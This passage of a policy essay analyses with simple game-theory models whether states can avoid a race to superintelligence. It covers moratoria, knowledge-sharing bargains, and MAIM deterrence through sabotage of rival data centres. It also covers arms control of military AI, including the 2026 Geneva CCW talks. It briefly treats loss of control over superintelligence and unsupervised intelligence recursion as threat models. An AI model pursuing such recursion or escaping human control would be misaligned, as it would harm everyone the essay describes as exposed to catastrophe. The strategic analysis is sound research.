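In the essay, a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats a moratorium as a delay to make the technology safe, after which one state still gets it first. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, or more than 0 if it shares in the benefits. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses C. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses has no chance of causing one.

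Suppose that two equally capable states compete for everything, at the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%, but racing also creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe (15% of 82%). The racing state's expected payoff is 0.695 − 0.123C, compared with 0.5 from a joint pause, so it prefers to pause if C is above 1.6.

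A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning. Racing too would raise that to 50%, but it would also raise the overall chance of catastrophe from 12.3% to 15%. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above 8.9.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to these equal states and to a leader with a 90% chance of winning when both states go at the same pace. The names come from the paper.

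| Stable outcome | Equal states | Strong leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Both race, or both pause ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

A strong leader can pause even if the laggard races, so its pause does not depend on trust. But the laggard will join only if it fears a catastrophe enough.

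Restraint is easier if the loser keeps more of the value. If it keeps 30%, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Uncertainty also helps, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. At the paper's higher level of uncertainty, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

These results assume that a pause removes all the danger. If a 5% chance of catastrophe remained and the chances of winning stayed the same, C would have to be above 2.7, rather than 1.6, for equal states to sustain a joint pause.

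*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments are coming to see a catastrophe as worse than they once did. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump called such fears a hoax. The evidence shows growing concern, but doesn't measure how bad any government thinks a catastrophe would be.

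### Why Tan reaches a different conclusion

In investment theory, a firm should normally wait longer before starting an irreversible project if a mistake would cost more. This does not hold in Tan's model, which seems to contradict the W/(W + D) threshold, because that threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse.

The essay's payoffs produce both results, because the expected damage, qD, appears in every payoff except the one for a joint pause. If the rival races, the damage cancels out, as it does for Tan, and racing is better by (1 − q)W however large D is. If the rival pauses, a state can avoid the damage by pausing too, so the threshold applies.

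The moratorium model lies between these cases. A state that pauses alone may still win with a safe system, so its restraint slightly reduces the danger. Pausing alone can therefore be worthwhile if C is large enough, though it never is in Tan's simplest case, where both players' systems are equally likely to fail.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and expects a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese system to 5%, holding back would be safer.

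### Governments that disagree about the danger

As in the RAND model, one sceptical government is enough to start a race. If W is 10 and D is 90, a government that estimates q at 5% races whatever its rival does. A rival that estimates q at 20% then races too, because it values racing at −18 and pausing alone at −26. Tan's assumption fits this case, because the rival cannot prevent the catastrophe by pausing alone.

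Two worried governments can end up in the same position if neither knows what the other thinks. Suppose that both put q at 20%, but each sees only a 40% chance that the other is worried enough to pause. Each needs to be 44% confident of that to pause itself, so both race. For both to pause, each must fear a catastrophe and have good reason to think that the other does too.

This makes public statements important. Chinese leaders who hear an American president dismiss the danger have reason to assume that his estimate of it is below the threshold, whatever his advisers believe privately. As long as they have reason to assume this, Tan's assumption describes the two governments better than the essay's does. That could change if an accident or new research convinced both governments of the danger, and each could see that the other was convinced.

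### Trading knowledge for restraint

A government that doesn't fear a catastrophe might still hold back in return for something it wants. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't making weapons.

In the model, two states do AI research over many periods. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and might be the breakthrough that wins the race. New technology sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the bargain ends and the race resumes.

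The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. But when the benefits of ordinary AI are fairly large and winning matters a lot, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it might still win. Both accept the bargain at a gap of two, but at three or more the leader sees too little threat to keep sharing.

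Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader offers one large payment, the laggard can take the money and then race. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. This partly addresses the problem with Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, in which China would have no way to hold the United States to its promises. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can enforce the bargain only until the breakthrough arrives.

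Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American and Soviet negotiators first agreed only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the weapons, several of which could have built some within a decade, objected that they would get nothing in return. The final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine states now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

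Stafford and Trager acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to this result, and that some studies found countries more likely to seek the bomb after receiving civilian nuclear help. AI knowledge could be even harder to share safely, since a method that improves a medical model may also improve a military one. The bargain leaves the leader free to keep pursuing the breakthrough. The leader might proceed more carefully without a competitor, but the model does not include the risk that the breakthrough itself causes a catastrophe.

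### Racing is also an equilibrium

The main weakness of the case for restraint is that mutual racing is also an equilibrium in a stag hunt. In the essay's model, if q is anywhere below 100%, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Stafford and Trager's bargain has the same problem, because the race that each side threatens to resume is an equilibrium too. Two states can therefore agree that racing is a mistake and still be unable to stop, because neither gains by stopping alone.

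Katzke and Futerman think governments could trust each other largely because each would recognise that the other was rational and had no reason to cheat. But a rational government also races if it expects its rival to race, so rationality alone doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no opponent is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing may cause the race it fears. They decline to say whether a country should race if its opponent were certain to. In 2025 they thought no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Their argument is weaker once governments say openly that they are racing.

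One solution is for a state to pause first, in view of its rival. When q is 20%, the rival then gets 0 if it pauses and −10 if it races alone. It should pause, and a state that foresees this can pause first without being exploited. When q is 5%, the rival would gain 5 by racing, so it would exploit the pause. The first state therefore has to judge its rival's view of the danger correctly. A short pause limits the harm from a mistake, which is also why Jervis favoured breaking large bargains into small ones.

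The two states could also stop together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Countries would keep the AI applications they already have, so they would give up less by joining. Both leading states would still have to consider the danger great enough to sign.

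## The view that threats of sabotage can prevent a race

A state that can't persuade its rival to sign an agreement might still stop the rival's project by sabotaging it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the fear of sabotage could keep every state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They expect that no great power would stand by while another built a superintelligence, because the builder could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone would share in the disaster if it didn't. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and a state that foresaw this would have little reason to start one.

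Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after a first strike.

### From espionage to physical attack

A worried state would first spy on a rival to find out what it is building. It could then secretly interfere with the training of a model, and later launch open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres are a last resort before wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. Starting at the bottom gives the racing state several chances to back down.

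Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, that states could carry out these threats. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies had lax security at the time, and Hendrycks and Khoja thought powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

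They also propose ways to keep the threat stable. States would tell one another which kinds of AI development they would sabotage and how far they might go. They would avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout, and would accept inspections so that no state had to rely on spies alone. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney suggests that states which favour MAIM could build data centres far from towns and military bases. An attack would then kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

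### The two decisions

Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, G the gain from winning the race and L the loss if sabotage succeeds. Suppose that the project would win if nobody interfered, and that holding back yields 0. A state then races if

(1 − s)G > sL,

which is the same as s < G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 5, only a chance of sabotage above two-thirds deters it. At s = 0.5, racing yields 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. At s = 0.8, it yields 2 − 4 = −2.

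The rival must also prefer sabotage to losing the race. Let H be the harm it suffers if the project succeeds, and K the expected cost of the retaliation that sabotage invites. Waiting costs the rival H, while sabotage costs it (1 − s)H + K. It therefore carries out the threat only if

sH > K.

If s is 0.8 and H is 10, K must be below 8. For example, if retaliation meant a war in which the rival would lose 100, the chance of that war would have to be below 8%.

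MAIM needs a method of sabotage that the racing state fears and the rival is willing to use. The next table uses invented values of s and K to show how this requirement could go unmet. G and H are 10, and L is 5.

| Method | s | K | Rival's gain from using it (10s − K) | Racing state's payoff (10 − 15s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
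| Physical attack | 0.8 | 9 | −1 | −2 |

The rival would use either of the first two methods, but a state that expected them would still race. The threat of a physical attack would deter the state if the state believed it, but the state has no reason to believe it, because attacking would leave the rival worse off.

The proposals for stability can close this gap. If states leave their projects less protected and an open cyberattack succeeds 70% of the time, the rival gains 5 by using it, and racing yields −0.5. If remote data centres reduce K for a physical attack from 9 to 6, the rival gains 2 by attacking, so the threat becomes credible. A second saboteur would also help, because if China and Russia each had an independent 50% chance of stopping an American project, their combined chance would be 75%, which is above two-thirds. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to sabotage than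 China because Russia has less hope of competing.

Some of this works only if a state chooses to stay vulnerable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States fortifies its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. This would lower s and raise K. They call the policy risky, but it would keep open the chance of a decisive American victory. The risk of theft also gives companies their own reason to improve their security.

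### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Tan argues that this can't work in a race to AGI, because the loser would have no second strike. MAIM avoids this problem because states would sabotage a rival's project before the rival had won. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that a state may use force to stop a weapon before it exists, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so K would be much higher.

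Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. A missile launch is unmistakable. The victim can see it in time to respond, knows who is responsible, and has surviving missiles that will almost certainly reach their targets. A state watching a rival's AI project may not know how advanced the project is, when to act, or whether sabotage would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A project that has broken down is no longer a threat, whoever broke it, so MAIM does not require anyone to identify the saboteur. This is a good answer with respect to the racing state's decision, and anonymity may even encourage sabotage by lowering K. But the victim could blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. The reply also doesn't address detection or the chance of success, which matter at least as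 much to a state that must act early.

### Does sabotage cost the racing state enough?

The most detailed criticism is David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), part of a series in which staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, give their own views. He sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the action that triggers a response. The feared act must be impossible without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must understand it. The deterring state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must exceed the gain, and the other side must respond to the prospect of harm and gain.

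Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. He admits that this is a small sample.

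The threat of sabotage is weaker if sabotage only delays a project. If a sabotaged project still has an even chance of winning later, the racing state's payoff after sabotage is 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0 instead of −5. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing then yields 10(1 − s), which is above 0 unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because either way it has no project. L in the inequality is then close to 0, so the state might as well try to complete its project.

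Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state which races anyway must spend heavily on protection, which slows its research, and that its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions and gives other states grounds for stronger action. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it only pushed the state towards less dangerous methods. These costs to the state raise L above 0, but whether they raise it enough depends on G. If superintelligence brings world domination and G is 100, an L of 5 deters the state only if sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time.

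A deterring state could instead raise L by threatening targets unrelated to AI. An L of 100 would reduce the required chance to one-half. Abecassis notes that this replaces deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, with deterrence by punishment, which harms the actor even if the act succeeds. He considers punishment far more dangerous because it is more likely to escalate. He acknowledges that cautious leaders might hold back even when the odds slightly favour racing, which would make deterrence easier than the inequality implies.

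The premise that superintelligence brings total domination therefore raises H, which makes a rival more willing to sabotage, but it also raises G, which makes the threat of sabotage less likely to deter. If the premise is true, it is easier to predict that sabotage will occur than that fear of it will produce restraint.

### Projects that rivals cannot see or reach

A state could also escape sabotage by hiding its project underground or dividing the work among many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that a rival could steal the state's model instead of destroying it, since theft would also let the rival catch up.

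These answers depend on AI continuing to need enormous data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced systems without such centres. They expect sabotage to slow AI development but not stop it permanently, because attacks on buildings can't undo that progress. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

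Even a large, visible data centre reveals little about the models inside it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, nuclear inspectors could measure neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say that no comparable measurement exists for AI.

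### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human involvement. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people.

Abecassis objects that a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack by itself. Each new AI model speeds up research a little more, and a model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research. Even developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training. A foreign government that relies on spies knows even less.

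He also finds a circular argument in the original proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't detect, and it may not be able to detect a recursion without those inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said precisely how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. States could also use minor acts of sabotage to show that a project had gone too far. These are fair points about vague threats in general, but everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while a recursion could begin inside a data centre without any visible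 change.

Abecassis considers it plausible that a recursion would finish too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney observes that MAIM works best at intermediate speeds, because rivals may notice very fast progress too late, and if progress is slow enough they can catch up without sabotage.

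Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of enough computing power to train the most capable models. Factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and a state would have longer to respond. But everyone would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI or wait longer for them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier red lines if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

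### War by mistake

So far the saboteur has been certain that its rival's project would succeed. If it thinks there is only a probability u of this, it prefers sabotage when

suH > K.

For an open cyberattack with s = 0.5, H = 10 and K = 2, u must be above 40%. If H is 100, because the government expects total domination, u only has to be above 4%. A government that believed the stakes were that high would attack even if it thought the project was probably harmless. One that dismissed superintelligence as fantasy would put u near zero and never attack, so its rival could race without fear of sabotage.

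Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how such a mistake could lead to nuclear war. Suppose AI helps companies find and repair flaws in their software until foreign hackers can no longer get in. A rival could then stop a project only with missiles. It might wrongly conclude that a particular data centre is training the most advanced model, perhaps because the other side has begun to hide its work, and fire on it. They also warn that MAIM works only if both governments already believe in it. A government that has never considered AI development a reason for war won't expect an attack.

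Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that agreed red lines and gradual escalation would reduce a risk that exists anyway. But they also hope that governments will come to accept sabotage as legitimate self-defence. That would lower K, making a justified threat more believable and a mistaken attack more likely. If K fell from 2 to 1 in the example with H = 10, the government would attack once its suspicion reached 20% instead of 40%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

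In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It did so during an open war, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether China or the United States would attack the other's data centres in peacetime.

### The chances that it would work

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He assumes the United States is ahead, though the same reasoning would apply if China were.

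| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The same estimates imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks delay American AI but the United States refuses to back down. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, but they show that someone can find MAIM's logic fairly persuasive and still consider the policy very dangerous.

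Wildeford and Delaney give one reason to doubt the last premise. An American president who negotiated under the threat of Chinese attacks might look weak at home, even if negotiating was the better choice. Delaney thinks the United States would give way more readily if China also slowed its programme, and that Washington could cite its own safety concerns as the reason. The sabotage would then have led to the kind of joint restraint described in the previous section.

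### Reducing the stakes instead

Some analysts at RAND prefer to reduce what a state stands to lose. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict over AI, but without disrupting American progress. They propose making the AI industry and the systems it depends on more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

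This conflicts with MAIM's advice to keep projects vulnerable. Suppose stronger protection lowers s to 0.3. With H at 10, a rival gains nothing overall from any attack that sets it back by more than 3, so sabotage becomes less likely, but racing now yields 5.5. Resilience prevents a race only if it also protects the country that comes second, so that G and H both fall. With s at 0.3 and L at 5, G would have to fall below about 2.1.

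A danger that both sides share also lowers G. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a series of game models to risks that accumulate, such as misuse of AI or its spread to more actors, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. If the shared danger reduces G from 10 to 4 in the racing state's inequality, the chance of sabotage needed to deter that state falls from 67% to 44%. The open cyberattack in the earlier table, which has a 50% chance of success, would then be enough.

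## The view that particular military uses can be limited by agreement

A fourth view is that states might agree to limit some military uses of AI while they keep competing over the rest, because armed forces use AI in many different weapons and for a great deal of office work. The views described so far instead treat AI as a single technology that states will race to develop, give up or fight over.

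### One race or many uses

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that militaries are adopting AI as a general technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and are not in an arms race. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who looked for rivals whose military spending grew abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and in an arms race by more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget, which Scharre thought was far too little to count as an arms race.

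He thinks the security dilemma is a better description, and his worries do not depend on how much anyone spends. One worry is that if an army automates its decisions to act faster, its rivals may feel they have to follow, until battles move too quickly for people to control or stop. Automated trading has caused similar trouble in financial markets, where prices sometimes collapse within minutes. Regulators can halt trading, but no regulator has authority over states.

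His other worry is poor testing. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the Pentagon, under pressure to stay on schedule, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Machine learning systems can fail in less familiar ways than aircraft, so an army that skips tests of them has less idea of what it has missed.

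Scharre's point about budgets probably still holds in 2026. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for that year, which is less than 2% of even its 2020 budget. Compared with the earlier $5 billion, the request implies growth of about 18% a year before inflation. That would be fast enough to meet Wallace's standard for an arms race if military spending as a whole grew at that rate. But the two figures cover different things, and there is no comparable series for China.

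His separation of commercial AI from arms is now harder to defend. He left out private investment because most of it did not go into weapons. Since then, American forces have used Claude, a commercial model, to help select targets in Iran, so money that Anthropic raises to serve office workers can also improve an army's targeting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Pentagon has also become more committed to autonomy and set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

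The war also supports Scharre's warning about haste. Officials ignored alerts to recheck old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. But people still approve targets, so the complete loss of control he feared has not happened.

### What makes arms control work

If AI is not one weapon, a government can ask of each military use whether a limit is worth having and whether it would last. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) answer these questions using the history of earlier weapons. States want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. The limit can last when the rule is clear, states can avoid breaking it by accident and see whether others comply, and few countries have to agree.

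Nuclear weapons are much more horrible than poison gas, yet most of the world has given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to military value, since no other weapon does what nuclear weapons do. They also find that simple bans last better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, states had banned only gas released from projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters and so did not technically break the ban.

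Accidents can end even a limit that both sides want. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. States have broken treaties in wartime and have kept to informal understandings, such as American and Soviet restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons. They usually hold back because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

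These findings can be put in terms of game theory. Let h be what a state loses by using a weapon that people find horrible, for instance through protests at home or the loss of allies. Let a be the military advantage of using the weapon against an enemy that does not, and b the advantage of using it, instead of going without, against an enemy that does.

| | Best choice | Game |
|---|---|---|
| h is above both a and b | Hold back, whatever the enemy does | No agreement needed |
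| h is between a and b, with b larger | Hold back if the enemy does | Stag hunt |
| h is below both a and b | Use the weapon, whatever the enemy does | Prisoner's dilemma, if both would prefer that neither used it |

Suppose a is 2 and b is 4. If h is 3, the states are in a stag hunt. A campaign that made the weapon disgraceful enough to raise h to 5 would remove the temptation to use it. If h fell to 1, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Only costs to the user count towards h, which helps explain why great suffering among victims has often not been enough to get a weapon banned.

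### Three uses compared

The next table applies Lamberth and Scharre's conditions to three uses of AI. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Use | Military value | Revulsion | Can a rival see a breach? | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that target people | High where jamming is common | High | Rarely | Many |
| AI that decides on a nuclear launch | Low for most nuclear powers | Very high | No | Nine |
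| Decision-support software | High | Moderate | No | Many |

The strongest public campaign is against autonomous weapons that target people, and a ban on attacking people without a human decision would be fairly simple to state. But compliance would be hard to check, because a drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one that a pilot steers, and an army can change the software after the inspectors leave. In such a case, Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones, because anyone can recognise them. That broader ban was easier to imagine in 2023 than it is now, because Russia and Ukraine have come to depend on these drones, and states find it easier to give up weapons they have not yet built into their forces.

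Jamming also weakens the fear of retaliation in kind, because an army loses piloted drones whenever its enemy jams them, whether or not the enemy's own drones are autonomous. The advantages a and b are therefore both large, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma.

Few governments would want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, since a software fault could destroy their own country. Only the nine nuclear-armed states would have to agree not to build one. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary probably couldn't observe how AI was used in nuclear command, but this matters less if each state has its own reasons not to automate the launch decision. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders might still want a system that could retaliate without them. A rule that humans must make the launch decision would also allow AI to interpret radar and satellite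 data, so a president could follow the rule and still order a launch because of a false warning.

Decision-support software is the hardest of the three to limit because it is useful, it is used out of sight in headquarters, and much of it is the same software that businesses use. States could regulate the procedure instead by requiring a person to check each target. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a draft UN text contained such a requirement until September 2026, when American and Russian delegates removed it during about 15 hours of amendments. An officer might have satisfied that requirement by spending 20 seconds on each target.

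### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. It has 128 member states and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army relied on them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped to repeat that success at the convention's review conference, which is held only every five years. The latest opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

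Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, as did Human Rights Watch and its allies. The conference's Swiss chair proposed two years for a legally binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026).

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, such as the European Union, speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the session had to stop. Delegates continued in informal meetings, where the objections shifted to individual words. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal shrank. He writes for Lex International, which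 campaigns for a treaty, but news reports agree with him about the outcome.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
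| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which retells a report in The Guardian, diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had sought a text that everyone could accept. The two governments used different tactics, but neither wanted a binding treaty.

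EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. Antena 3 reports that China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. Reports differ on France and Germany's positions. IBTimes UK lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among the opponents. Stanciuc reports that France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts and that Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding, which may explain the discrepancy.

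The final decision gives a group of government experts two years to draft the instrument. The group will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. The decision does not settle which weapons the rules will cover or whether they will prohibit anything. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one.

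### How consensus gives every state a veto

CCW members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member objects. Suppose the possible rules range in strength from 0, meaning nothing new, to 10, a complete ban. If 126 members would accept anything up to 8, one would accept up to 3 and one would accept only 0, a majority could adopt rules of strength 8, but consensus would yield 0.

This can happen even when opposition is rare. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%.

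A veto also gives its holder an advantage in bargaining. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted a treaty softened their position in the last hours of the Geneva talks because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia had less to fear, because failure would have left it free to build what it liked, and the side more willing to see talks collapse can usually demand more. The veto will still apply in 2028, so two more years of drafting won't by themselves make a binding text easier to adopt.

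The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can pass a resolution by majority vote. Its First Committee deals with disarmament. According to the Red Cross statement that A News quotes, 163 states supported a resolution in that committee in October 2026 calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is 84% of the UN's 193 members. But the resolution does not oblige any state to do anything, so states gave up little by supporting it.

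Support for a binding treaty is also probably lower than the vote suggests. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counts 130 countries in favour of such a treaty and about a dozen against. If that count is right, at least 33 of the 163 states that voted for negotiations had not endorsed a binding treaty.

The majority could write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008 after failing to get one through it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty can be much stricter, because the countries that object stay away. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the cluster munitions ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would change their behaviour only indirectly, by raising h, what a state loses by using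 a weapon that most of the world has outlawed.

### The case against new rules

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. On this view, an attack by a drone that can't comply with that law is already illegal, and a drone that can comply should stay legal.

The war in Ukraine also provides a military argument against a ban, since a state that obeyed one while its enemy ignored it would be more exposed to jamming. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, was not talking about autonomous weapons when he recently warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", but the remark sums up this objection.

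Opponents have a further reason to wait, because states that regulate a new weapon often misjudge how it will develop. In 1899 states banned bullets that expand on impact, but police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. In 1907 states prohibited bombing "undefended" cities, without foreseeing how badly air defences would work. A ban drafted now might outlaw a weapon that later turned out to cause less unintended harm than a frightened soldier would.

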